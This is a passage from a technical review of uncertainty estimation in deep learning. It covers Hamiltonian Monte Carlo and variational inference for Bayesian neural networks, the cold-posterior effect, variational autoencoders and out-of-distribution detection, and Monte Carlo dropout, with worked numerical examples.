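Markov chain Monte Carlo methods draw weight settings one after another so that, in a long enough run, each region of settings turns up as often as its posterior probability requires. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) does this by simulating a particle that slides over a landscape. The particle's position is the list of all the weights, and its height is the energy

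$$U(w)=-\log p(D\mid w)-\log p(w).$$

Settings with high posterior probability are valleys. The unknown denominator of Bayes' rule would only raise the whole landscape by a constant, so the method never needs it. One iteration has four steps:

1. Draw a random momentum $r$ for every weight from a standard Gaussian.
2. Simulate the motion in small steps of size $\Delta$. Each step updates $r$ to $r-\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla U(w)$, then $w$ to $w+\Delta r$, then $r$ again as before, using the gradient at the new position.
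3. Compare the total energy $E=U(w)+\tfrac12\lVert r\rVert^2$ at the start and end. Accept the end point with probability $\min(1,e^{E_{\text{start}}-E_{\text{end}}})$, and otherwise stay at the starting point.
4. Record the current weights and begin again with a new momentum.

A perfect simulation would conserve energy, so every proposed move would be accepted. Finite steps introduce errors, and an energy increase of 0.5 lowers the acceptance probability to 61%. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes the accept-or-reject step as essential to the method's validity and as the feature that separates it from gradient-based optimization. After sampling, the user discards the early samples, known as burn-in, and averages the predictions of the rest.

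In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues used 512 of Google's TPU chips to run HMC on modern networks. For a 20-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, each sample took 70,248 simulation steps, and each step required a gradient over the whole training set. Making the steps 50 times larger cut the average acceptance probability from 72% to 12.5%. They presented the method as a scientific tool rather than a practical one, since the CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data.

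They also checked whether three independent runs agreed, using a diagnostic that compares the variance of the pooled runs with the variance within each. A value near 1 indicates agreement. About 91% of the predicted class probabilities had a value below 1.1, but some individual weights had very large values. The runs had settled in different parts of weight space but made mostly the same predictions. The averaged predictions were more accurate than those of 50 separately trained networks and had a higher log-likelihood, but on corrupted pictures they did worse than those from ordinary training.

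HMC is exact only in the limit of an infinitely long run. In *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sheinkman and Wade (2025) fitted networks to 500 noisy measurements of a one-dimensional curve. HMC gave the most accurate predictions for networks with one hidden layer, but its intervals for the curve were too narrow. They suggest that the sampler may not have explored all the modes of the posterior. If this can happen with one input variable, practitioners with large networks cannot assume that a sampler's draws represent the true posterior.

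### Fitting a simpler distribution instead

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimization, adjusting the parameters $\theta$ of a simple distribution $q(w\mid\theta)$ to bring it close to the posterior. In the mean-field version each weight has its own Gaussian, with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, and the weights are independent of one another. The best-known algorithm of this kind is Bayes by Backprop, from Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*. It minimizes

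$$\mathcal F(\theta)=\mathrm{KL}\big[q(w\mid\theta)\,\|\,p(w)\big]-\mathbb E_{q}\big[\log p(D\mid w)\big].$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much $q$ differs from the prior. The second is small when weights drawn from $q$ fit the data. The negative of $\mathcal F$ is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Minimizing $\mathcal F$ also minimizes the divergence between $q$ and the true posterior, because the two quantities differ only by $\log p(D)$, which does not depend on $\theta$.

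Each training step draws a random number $\varepsilon_j$ from a standard Gaussian for every weight and sets $w_j=\mu_j+\sigma_j\varepsilon_j$. The algorithm then computes

$$\log q(w\mid\theta)-\log p(w)-\log p(D\mid w)$$

for the sampled weights, finds its gradient with respect to every $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ by ordinary backpropagation, and moves the parameters a small distance downhill. Blundell and colleagues write $\sigma_j=\log(1+e^{\rho_j})$ and adjust $\rho_j$, which keeps the standard deviation positive.

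In the one-weight network, a single measurement, $y=1$ at $x=1$, gives an exact posterior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.71. Training starts at $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$ and, for simplicity, adjusts $\sigma$ directly. If $\varepsilon=-1$, the sampled weight is −1, and the gradients are −3 for $\mu$ and 2 for $\sigma$. With a step size of 0.1, $\mu$ becomes 0.3 and $\sigma$ becomes 0.8, both closer to the exact values. If $\varepsilon=1$, the gradients are 1 and 0, so $\mu$ moves away from 0.5, to −0.1, and $\sigma$ stays at 1. The steps are noisy but correct on average, and here they lead to the exact posterior because it is itself Gaussian.

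Predictions are again averages over sampled weights, now drawn from the fitted $q$. The method doubles the number of parameters because each weight has a mean and a standard deviation.

Its main weakness is the assumption of independence, which causes errors even with two weights. Let $y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ plus noise, with the same unit variances as before, and take nine measurements at the input (1, 1). The measurements determine the sum $w_1+w_2$ quite well but provide no information about the difference. The two weights therefore have a strong negative correlation in the exact posterior. The best mean-field approximation cannot represent this correlation and gives each weight a variance of 0.1.

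| New input | Exact epistemic variance | Mean-field epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), as in the data | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| (1, −1), never tested | 2.00 | 0.20 |

The approximation overestimates uncertainty where there are data and greatly underestimates it where there are none. Wilson and Izmailov found the same kind of overconfidence in a real network when they compared mean-field inference with a near-exact answer from 200 HMC chains. The mean-field error bars were much too narrow between clusters of data.

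Wide networks can fail in the opposite direction. In Sheinkman and Wade's experiment, mean-field inference on networks with 1,000 or more sigmoid units (another S-shaped activation) returned the prior regardless of the data. They cite a theorem that predicts this for activations that, like tanh and the sigmoid, are symmetric about a point. With ReLU units the method worked, and its intervals covered the true curve better than those from HMC. Mean-field inference is therefore not always the worse choice in practice, but how well it works depends on the activation function, the width and the data.

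### What a prior on weights implies

Better inference cannot correct a bad prior, and a prior on weights is hard to judge. BNNs usually place an independent zero-mean Gaussian prior on each weight. Unlike a kernel, this prior is hard to interpret until one works out which functions it makes probable.

Width alone can change those functions drastically. If every weight in $f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{H}v_j\tanh(w_jx)$ has a prior variance of 1, the variance of the output approaches $H$ far from $x=0$, because each tanh is close to −1 or 1 there. The typical size of the output is then around 10 with 100 units and around 100 with 10,000 units. Practitioners therefore often divide the prior variance by the width of the preceding layer. Neal showed that with suitable scaling, a network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process as its width goes to infinity.

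A prior's effect on predictions is harder to calculate in deep networks, so in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) sampled weights for a 20-layer image classifier from the standard Gaussian prior. A typical sample assigned high probability to the same few classes for every photograph. They judged this a poor prior because nobody who hadn't seen any data would expect nearly all pictures to show the same thing.

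Wilson and Izmailov defend simple priors by arguing that a prior over weights has no meaning apart from the network's architecture, and that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across a whole image, already favours sensible functions. Passing CIFAR-10 images through a convolutional network with random weights raised the accuracy of a simple kernel classifier from 54% to 71%. On handwritten digits, networks with random weights also produced more similar outputs for two images of the same digit than for images of different digits.

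The HMC results of Izmailov and colleagues partly support this defence. On film reviews, three differently shaped priors led to accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%, and a wide range of prior variances worked well. Izmailov and colleagues explain that each sampled network may be overconfident, but an average of overconfident networks that disagree can be well calibrated. This also answers the complaint about concentrated classes. However, good results after training do not make the prior an accurate description of anyone's beliefs, and they are only weak evidence about predictions for inputs on which the data have no bearing.

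### Cold posteriors

If the prior and the noise model are right, the exact posterior should give the best predictions on average. Wenzel and colleagues reported that for two standard networks it did worse than ordinary training. They raised the posterior to a power set by a temperature $T$:

$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto\big[p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}.$$

Setting $T=1$ gives Bayes' rule. A lower temperature sharpens the distribution, as if each observation had occurred $1/T$ times. In the one-weight network, a temperature of $T$ multiplies the epistemic variance by $T$, so after four measurements a temperature of 0.1 reduces the variance at $x=1$ from 0.2 to 0.02. The image classifier improved at temperatures below 0.1, and at 0.0001 it was still better than with ordinary training. A network that classified film reviews did best between about 0.01 and 0.2. This cold-posterior effect seriously challenged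 the field because it suggested that more accurate inference would make predictions worse.

Wenzel and colleagues checked their sampler for errors, since it used gradients from small batches of data and had no accept-or-reject step. On small artificial problems, the sampler agreed closely with HMC, and both did best at $T=1$. Changing the prior variance did not remove the effect in the image classifier, and the effect was stronger in larger networks. They suspected that the prior was the cause but could not confirm it.

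Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the effect to data augmentation, which adds flipped and shifted copies of the training images. The standard formula does not properly count the extra evidence from these copies, and a lower temperature may compensate. The effect disappeared from the image classifier without augmentation. On film reviews, which neither study augmented, their HMC runs did best at $T=1$.

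Other explanations concern the labels and the prior. People who assemble a data set tend to keep clear examples, so its labels contain less noise than the model assumes and each label should carry more weight. But *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that such curation explains only part of the effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with curation alone, with data augmentation alone and with the prior alone, which makes a single cause unlikely. The effect also occurs outside image classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that agents that learned with Bayesian networks scored higher in simple video games at lower temperatures.

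*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) includes a result by Zhang, Wu and colleagues that connects these explanations. They proved that a wrong prior or noise model produces the effect only if the Bayesian posterior underfits, meaning that it fits even the training data less well than it could. Lowering the temperature reduces the underfitting by giving the data more influence.

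The approximation can also contribute to the cold-posterior effect. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) tested several inference methods with four families of priors on three image datasets, without data augmentation. The choice of prior family made little difference. Mean-field inference showed a pronounced cold-posterior effect, while results for the Laplace approximation varied. The paper cites evidence that mean-field methods can overestimate the variance of predictions, as happens at (1, 1) in the two-weight example. A temperature of 0.53 would correct the variance there, but it would also reduce the variance at (1, −1) from 0.20 to 0.11, when the correct value is 2.

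Cheng and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature on held-out data. This is sensible for predictions on similar data, but it weakens the original case for BNNs because the width of the distribution then depends on a validation set as well as Bayes' rule. The example also shows that tuning on familiar inputs can make the error bars worse on unfamiliar ones.

### A weather model with uncertain weights

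In larger networks, it is harder to choose a prior, and exploring the posterior takes more computation. Hu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting*, partly avoid both problems by starting from a trained network. Their model, Pangu-Bayes, predicts 69 atmospheric variables globally in six-hour steps. They first trained it in the ordinary way, then gave each weight a Gaussian distribution whose mean started at the trained value. They centred the prior on the same value and fitted the Gaussians' means and standard deviations by mean-field variational inference.

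Each ensemble contains 48 forecasts, made from eight draws of the weights with six random perturbations of the atmospheric state per draw. The law of total variance splits the ensemble's variance into the average variance within a weight draw, which measures uncertainty about the atmosphere, and the variance between the means of the draws, which measures uncertainty about the model.

On 90 tropical cyclones from 2023, the system's errors were lower than those of competing systems by an average of 54% for track, 17% for central pressure and 25% for wind speed. The pressure and wind figures are weak evidence that uncertain weights help, because they rely on a separate small network for storm intensity. A more direct test compared forecasts that varied only the weights with forecasts that varied only the atmosphere. Varying the weights gave the lower intensity error for at least one starting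 time in 58 of 88 cyclones, and varying the atmosphere gave the lower track error for at least one starting time in 69. This is an easy standard to meet, and 49 cyclones counted towards both totals. In the cases that Hu and colleagues examined more closely, varying the weights usually produced tracks that were more spread out but less accurate.

The weight distribution also differs from a standard Bayesian posterior. Hu and colleagues multiplied the divergence from the prior by 0.0001 during the variational stage, then dropped that term and trained the distributions further to improve the forecast score directly. The resulting forecast spread depends on these choices as well as on the data. It was still too narrow for wind at several forecast times, and it does not include uncertainty about the architecture.

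### Newer samplers

Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that sampling is now practical. They recommend training several networks in the ordinary way, then starting a sampler from each in parallel, so that no chain has to search for a good region first. They report that sampling then takes about as long as the initial training. They also consider a strict accept-or-reject step unnecessary, because it rejects too many proposals in high dimensions and because a poor starting point or too few samples usually causes larger errors than the simulation does.

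Sommer and Rügamer support their position with recent results on much larger networks than those in the early HMC studies. For an image classifier with 11.2 million weights, sampling achieved an average log predictive density of −0.26 (higher is better), compared with −0.30 for an ensemble of separately trained networks. For a classifier with 22 million weights, the figures were −0.77 and −0.99, with equal accuracy. In a language model with 8 billion weights, sampling 218 million of them raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs from 0.80 to 0.95, but the model's loss on English text rose from 4.20 to 4.40. They selected these examples to make a case, so the figures show what sampling can achieve rather than what a typical user should expect. Other approaches are less developed. Sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a population of weight settings in parallel, can still require too much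 computation for large networks, according to *Investigating Batch Inference in a Sequential Monte Carlo Framework for Neural Networks* (2026).

*Reliable uncertainty estimates in deep learning with efficient Metropolis-Hastings algorithms* (Schmal and Mäder, 2026) tested the value of the accept-or-reject step. Computing the step on small batches of data let the experiments run on a single graphics processor. On CIFAR-10, with a network of about 300,000 weights, adding the step to an otherwise identical sampler changed accuracy from 86.9% to 86.8% and calibration error from 1.7% to 1.5%. These small differences support Sommer and Rügamer's view. The most accurate method in the comparison was Schmal and Mäder's other algorithm, which reached 92.2%, compared with 87.0% for variational inference and 87.9% for an ensemble, but it does not converge to the true posterior.

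## Variational autoencoders: a probability distribution over hidden codes

A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns from inputs alone, so unlike Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks, it does not need labelled examples, which can be scarce. It compresses each input into a probability distribution over codes, and learns to approximately rebuild the input from a code drawn from that distribution. The spread of the distribution shows how precisely the input determines the code. A smudged picture of a handwritten 7, for example, may fit a wider range of codes than a sharp one.

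In *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), Kingma and Welling aimed to make models with hidden variables practical for large data sets. Sampling-based methods typically needed a separate sampling loop for every data point. Kingma and Welling instead trained one network to estimate the distribution of the code for any input in a single pass. On handwritten digits and pictures of a face, their method learned faster and reached a better solution than the wake-sleep algorithm, the only comparable method they knew of. Extra code dimensions did not cause overfitting.

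### Encoder, decoder and the ELBO

A VAE assumes that each input $x$ arises in two steps. The model first draws a code $z$ from a prior $p(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian. The decoder, a network with weights $\theta$, then maps $z$ to a probability distribution over inputs, $p_\theta(x\mid z)$, from which $x$ is drawn.

Recovering the code from an input requires the posterior $p_\theta(z\mid x)=p_\theta(x\mid z)\,p(z)/p_\theta(x)$. The decoder is a neural network, so the denominator has no closed form, as in a BNN. The encoder, a second network with weights $\phi$, therefore approximates the posterior with a Gaussian $q_\phi(z\mid x)$. For each input, it outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every dimension of the code.

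The training objective follows from Bayes' rule, which gives $p(x)=p(x,z)/p(z\mid x)$ for every code $z$. Taking logarithms, adding and subtracting $\log q(z\mid x)$, and averaging over codes from the encoder leads to

$$\log p(x)=\mathbb E_{q}\!\left[\log\frac{p(x,z)}{q(z\mid x)}\right]+\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big].$$

The divergence on the right is never negative, so the first term is a lower bound on $\log p(x)$. This is the ELBO for codes. Since $p(x,z)=p(x\mid z)\,p(z)$, it splits into two parts:

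$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_{q}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)\big]}_{\text{reconstruction}}-\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big[q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big]}_{\text{divergence from the prior}}.$$

The reconstruction term is high when codes from the encoder let the decoder reproduce the input. The divergence penalizes code distributions that are very narrow or centred far from the prior's mean. For a Gaussian code distribution and a standard normal prior, it equals $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$ per dimension.

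A linear model with a one-number code shows the trade-off. Let $x=2z+\text{noise}$, where $z$ and the noise both have mean 0 and variance 1. For the input $x=3$, three possible encoders give these results:

| Encoder's distribution for $z$ | Reconstruction | Divergence from the prior | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 1 (ignores the input) | −7.42 | 0 | −7.42 |
| Mean 1.5, variance 0.01 (almost exact copy) | −0.94 | 2.93 | −3.87 |
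| Mean 1.2, variance 0.2 (exact posterior) | −1.50 | 1.12 | −2.62 |

The exact posterior has the highest ELBO, which equals $\log p(3)$. The posterior mean of 1.2 gives an average reconstruction of 2.4 instead of 3, because part of the input is explained by noise under the model.

Training adjusts both networks to raise the ELBO over the whole data set. A better encoder tightens the bound, and a better decoder makes the data more probable.

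### Learning through a random draw

The reconstruction term is an average over random codes whose distribution depends on the encoder's outputs, so its gradient with respect to the encoder's parameters is hard to estimate. A general-purpose estimator multiplies $\log p(x\mid z)$ by the gradient of $\log q(z\mid x)$, but Kingma and Welling considered it impractical because its variance is very high.

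Their solution, the reparameterization trick, takes the random number from a fixed distribution and then shifts and stretches it:

$$z=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

For a given $\varepsilon$, the code is a smooth function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so ordinary backpropagation can carry gradients from the decoder's error through the code to the encoder's weights. Bayes by Backprop uses the same step to learn a distribution over a network's weights.

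In the linear model, suppose the encoder starts with $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$ for the input $x=3$. If $\varepsilon=0.5$, the code is 0.5 and the decoder predicts 1, which is too low. The gradient for $\mu$ is 4, so training raises $\mu$. The reparameterized and general-purpose estimators both give a gradient of 6 on average over draws of $\varepsilon$, but the variance is 16 for the first and about 226 for the second. Kingma and Welling found that one draw per input was enough with batches of 100 inputs.

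### What the spread of a code measures

In the linear model, the prior contributes a precision of 1 to the posterior over the code, and the input contributes $2^2=4$. The posterior is therefore

$$p(z\mid x)=\mathcal N(0.4x,\ 0.2).$$

The variance of the code is 0.2 for every input, regardless of the amount of training data. It is 0.2 even for $x=1000$, although inputs have a standard deviation of about 2.2 under the model. The variance of the code therefore can't be used to detect unfamiliar inputs.

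With a nonlinear decoder, the spread can vary between inputs. It is large where changing the code hardly changes the decoder's output. In the linear model, reducing the slope from 2 to 0.5 would raise the variance to 0.8. If the decoder ignored the code completely, a failure known as posterior collapse, the variance would be 1. The spread measures uncertainty about one input's code given a fixed decoder, not uncertainty about the decoder itself.

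This uncertainty is neither clearly aleatoric nor clearly epistemic. A second noisy measurement of the same object would cut the variance from 0.2 to 0.11, so it is not pure noise, but measuring a million other objects would leave it at 0.2.

The spread of a single code dimension can also be arbitrary. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) cites a proof by Khemakhem and colleagues that an ordinary VAE is unidentifiable, meaning the data cannot determine which of several sets of codes is right. In the linear model, changing the slope to −2 and reversing the sign of every code gives the same distribution of inputs. With two dimensions and a standard Gaussian prior, one can rotate the codes by any angle and let the decoder undo the rotation. If the dimensions have variances of 0.2 and 1, a 45-degree rotation gives both a variance of 0.6. Khemakhem and colleagues also showed that codes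 can become identifiable, up to reordering and simple rescaling, if the prior depends on an additional observed variable.

### When repeated sampling gets the label "epistemic"

Despite this, some papers call the spread of codes epistemic uncertainty. *I Know What I Don't Know* (2026), whose method combines several pieces of evidence to reach a conclusion, uses the term for the encoder's variance because it reflects the quality of the evidence. This is reasonable if the unknown quantity is the code, since better evidence about the same case would reduce the variance. But it does not fit the definition used for the other model families, which is uncertainty about the model or its parameters. *Uncertainty Quantification on Graph Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a VAE's spread as uncertainty about the representation of one observation, and reserves model uncertainty for a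 BNN's weight distribution.

In *Bayesian Autoencoder for Medical Anomaly Detection*, Roy (2025) trained a VAE mainly on brain MRI slices without tumours. For each new slice, the system draws five codes and reconstructs the image from each. Roy calls the variance between the reconstructions epistemic uncertainty and the average pixel noise predicted by the decoder aleatoric uncertainty. The calculation has the same form as the law of total variance, but it averages over codes, whereas a BNN would average over weights. In the linear model, the variance between reconstructions would be $2^2\times0.2=0.8$ for every input, however many scans the model was trained on.

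On a test set of 30 normal and 30 abnormal slices, the variance between reconstructions detected tumours with an AUROC of 0.644, compared with 0.846 for the predicted pixel noise. If the variance measured unfamiliarity, it would probably have done better on scans with tumours. Removing it from the full system did lower the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.790, but 60 slices are too few to establish such a small difference.

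The label would be easier to justify if the score fell with more training images of the same kind and rose for unfamiliar ones. There is no built-in reason to expect either behavior when the score is based only on repeated draws from a fixed encoder. Using a distribution over the weights gives a reason to expect the first, and often the second, although a poor approximation can still fail to produce them.

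Another approach uses a VAE only to generate data and a different model to estimate uncertainty. Alsafadi, Yaseen and Wu (2024), in *An Investigation on Machine Learning Predictive Accuracy Improvement and Uncertainty Reduction*, trained a VAE on 200 simulations of a boiling water reactor and generated 500 artificial examples. They used a BNN to estimate the uncertainty in predictions of how much steam the coolant contained. Adding the artificial data improved accuracy and reduced the estimated uncertainty. The reduction needs some caution because the BNN treats the artificial examples as new evidence, although the VAE that generated them was trained only on the original 200 simulations.

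### Likelihood as a test for unfamiliar inputs

The probability density $p(x)$ that a VAE assigns to an input may also indicate whether the input is unfamiliar. In the linear model, $\log p(x)$ is −2.6 at $x=3$ and about −100,000 at $x=1000$, so the density distinguishes the strange input even though the spread of the code does not. For a real VAE, one estimates $p(x)$ by drawing codes from the encoder and averaging $p(x\mid z)\,p(z)/q(z\mid x)$.

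Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that this signal can be misleading. They trained several types of generative model on CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles, then tested them on photographs of house numbers. VAEs gave the house numbers higher likelihoods than pictures like those they had trained on. So did PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and Glow, which converts images into codes by reversible steps and can compute the likelihood exactly.

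Nalisnick and colleagues reported Glow's results in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. A model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.46 on new CIFAR-10 pictures and 2.39 on house numbers. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. A model trained on pictures of clothing averaged 2.96 on clothing and 1.83 on handwritten digits. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

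Their explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution, with about the same average pixel values but less variation. The linear model has a similar weakness. Its inputs have mean 0 and variance 5, and their average log density is −2.22. Inputs with mean 0 and variance 0.5 would average −1.77, because they lie nearer the peak. This small advantage in each dimension adds up to a very large one over thousands of dimensions. If the explanation is right, moving pixel values towards mid-grey should raise the likelihood, and Nalisnick and colleagues found that it did. Their mathematical argument applies to a restricted form of Glow and uses a rough approximation, so it is only suggestive for VAEs.

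*Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?* (Glazunov and Zarras, 2022) reviews several fixes. Outlier exposure adds selected unusual images to the training data. Likelihood ratios compare the model with a second one that has learned only image backgrounds, to cancel out the background's effect. Both methods require some advance knowledge of what will be unusual or irrelevant, and earlier work found that likelihood ratios performed poorly with a Bayesian VAE.

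A typicality test instead checks whether the likelihoods of a group of inputs are close to the usual values for training data. In the linear example, a large group averaging −1.77 would be suspicious because that is higher than the expected −2.22. However, an unfamiliar group that happened to average −2.22 would pass. The Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC) averages the likelihoods from several models and subtracts their variance, which penalizes inputs on which the models disagree.

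### A posterior over the decoder's weights

WAIC requires several plausible models, which Bayesian inference over the weights can provide. Suppose the slope of the linear decoder must be learned from $n$ inputs. For large $n$, the posterior variance of the slope near 2 is about $3.1/n$. With the code fixed at its mean of $0.4x$, this uncertainty adds a variance of about $0.5x^2/n$ to the reconstruction.

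| Source of variance in the reconstruction | $x=3$ | $x=1000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Code, with any amount of training data | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Decoder's slope, after 100 training inputs | 0.045 | 5,000 |
| Decoder's slope, after 10,000 training inputs | 0.00045 | 50 |

The variance from the slope shrinks as training data accumulate and is much larger for the strange input, so it passes both tests for epistemic uncertainty. With a nonlinear decoder, the variance is less certain to be much larger for a strange input, because the output may level off far from the data.

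In an appendix to their original paper, Kingma and Welling derived a version with a distribution over the decoder's weights, but they left experiments to others. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019) implemented this idea in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sampling decoder weights with a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that uses small batches of data. They did not simply average the likelihoods from the different decoders. Nalisnick and colleagues had already averaged likelihoods over five separately trained Glow models, and pictures of house numbers still received higher likelihoods than the training pictures.

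Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato instead measured disagreement. For $M$ decoders, they divide each decoder's likelihood for an input by the sum over all the decoders, which gives weights $w_1,\dots,w_M$, and compute

$$D(x)=\frac{1}{\sum_m w_m^2}.$$

If five decoders give the same likelihood, each weight is 0.2 and $D=5$. If one decoder has a weight of 0.96 and the others 0.01 each, $D$ is 1.08. A low value indicates disagreement among the decoders and suggests an unfamiliar input. The score reportedly outperformed earlier detection methods by a clear margin on common benchmarks.

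For large images, the score $D$ is very sensitive to small differences between decoders. If two decoders differ by 5 in log-likelihood, $D$ is 1.01, close to its minimum of 1. Over 3,072 pixel values, that is less than 0.002 per value, which could easily occur for a familiar image too. The encoder can also cause errors, because the likelihood estimate depends on the codes it produces, and an encoder with fixed weights may produce poor ones for an unfamiliar input. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato therefore also tested a version in which each decoder has its own encoder.

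Glazunov and Zarras compared three ways to obtain the distribution over decoder weights: variational inference, sampling, and a Gaussian fitted to successive weight values near the end of ordinary training. They also proposed two simple scores, which outperformed the existing ones in their tests on image data sets.

*Laplacian Autoencoders for Learning Stochastic Representations* (2022) applies the Laplace approximation to the weights of both the encoder and the decoder, which gives a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. It also approximates the network as a linear function of its weights near that centre, so the Gaussian over weights gives a Gaussian over reconstructions without repeated sampling. However, the approximation represents only models close to the trained one.

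### An evidential autoencoder

A weight posterior requires several decoders or curvature calculations. Evidential methods try to avoid this cost by training a single network to output a distribution over the parameters of another distribution. Wang (2026), in *ELVAE*, applies the idea to VAE codes. For each dimension of the code, the encoder outputs four numbers, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which define

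$$\sigma^2\sim\mathrm{InvGamma}(\alpha,\beta),\qquad \mu\mid\sigma^2\sim\mathcal N(\gamma,\sigma^2/\nu),\qquad z\mid\mu,\sigma^2\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2).$$

The centre $\mu$ of the code is now uncertain too. The total variance of the code has two parts, the expected variability around the centre and the variance of the centre itself:

$$\mathbb E[\sigma^2]=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\mu)=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

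Wang calls the second part epistemic, but no amount of data could determine its share of the variance. The decoder receives only $z$, whose distribution depends only on $\gamma$, $\alpha$ and $c=\beta(1+1/\nu)$. For example, with $\gamma$ fixed and $\alpha=3$, the settings $\nu=1,\beta=1$ and $\nu=3,\beta=1.5$ both give $c=2$, so they produce the same distributions of codes and reconstructions. Yet the supposedly epistemic share of the variance is 50% in the first case and 25% in the second.

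In *Theoretical Study on the Evidential Learning-based Variational Autoencoder* (2026), Wang proved that the divergence from the prior selects exactly one split during training for each combination of values of the three identifiable quantities. The choice of prior therefore affects the split. The two priors above imply the same distribution of codes, but if the encoder returned that distribution, the epistemic share would be 50% under one prior and 25% under the other.

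Under the selected split, moving a code away from the centre of the prior also has the unwelcome effect of reducing its supposed epistemic uncertainty, if the other quantities stay the same. For example, with $\alpha=3$, $c=2$ and the prior from Wang's experiments, the epistemic share is one half for a code centred at 0 but only one sixth for a code centred at 2.

Wang used images of handwritten digits and clothing to test what the trained quantity measures. The test changed each image's code with random noise, using more noise where $\mathrm{Var}(\mu)$ was larger, and a separate classifier checked whether the decoded image changed class. On digits, averaged over three training runs, the class changed 1.98 times as often for the 20% of images with the highest epistemic scores as for the 20% with the lowest. On clothing, the average ratio was 1.66.

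These ratios partly reflect the design of the test, because images with high scores also received more noise. When every image of the same class received the same amount of noise, the ratios fell to 1.33 for digits and 1.16 for clothing, eliminating about two thirds and three quarters of the excess over 1, respectively. One of the three clothing runs had a ratio of only 1.04. Ranking digits by $1/\nu$ instead, with equal noise for every image, gave a ratio of 1.69, so the encoder's outputs do contain some information about sensitivity. In a smaller experiment, an encoder that output only the three identifiable quantities gave similar ratios, which suggests that the fourth output is unnecessary for this purpose.

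Sensitivity to noise also differs from whether the model reconstructs an image correctly in the first place. When used to detect images that the classifier misread even without added noise, the evidential score $\mathrm{Var}(\mu)$ had an AUROC of 0.535 on digits and 0.468 on clothing. Simple reconstruction error did better on both data sets, at 0.630 and 0.618, as did the code variance of an ordinary VAE, at 0.563 and 0.525.

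## Bayesian deep learning: cheaper approximations for large networks

Few people who train large networks have the computing power to run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and most already have a network they don't want to replace. Bayesian deep learning (BDL) therefore starts from ordinary training and looks for an approximate posterior that takes little extra computation. An approximation that fits the existing network is more useful to engineers than an exact posterior they can't compute. The doctoral thesis *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) describes this attitude: "we are not going to fight progress in deep learning" by rebuilding it around hand-made priors on weights.

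In the position paper *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*, Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) argue that research concentrates on accuracy with large image and text data sets and neglects small data sets, models that must keep learning, and decisions about which data to collect next. A distribution over the weights can help with all three.

The position paper identifies computation as the main obstacle and acknowledges that scientists searching for new materials or drugs still prefer Gaussian processes. It also sets the demanding standard that uncertainty estimates should cost no more than ordinary training, because otherwise the money might be better spent on a more accurate network.

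### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a guard against overfitting. At each training step it switches off every unit with some probability $p$, so that no unit can rely on a particular partner. Most users turn dropout off when they make predictions. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on:

1. Train the network with dropout.
2. For a new input, run the network several times, switching off a new random set of units each time.
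3. Average the predictions, and use their spread as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Switching off unit $j$ has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights $w_j$ to zero. The method therefore implies this distribution over them:

$$q(w_j)=(1-p)\,\delta_{m_j}+p\,\delta_0.$$

Here $m_j$ stands for the trained weights, and $\delta$ is a point mass, which puts all its probability on one value. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that training with dropout and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) approximately maximizes an ELBO for this distribution. Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, call this a loose interpretation of dropout as variational inference. The method's practical advantage is that anyone whose network already contains dropout can try it without retraining. The software library *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage,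 Laurent and colleagues, 2025) groups it with methods for cases where retraining requires heavy computation or is impossible.

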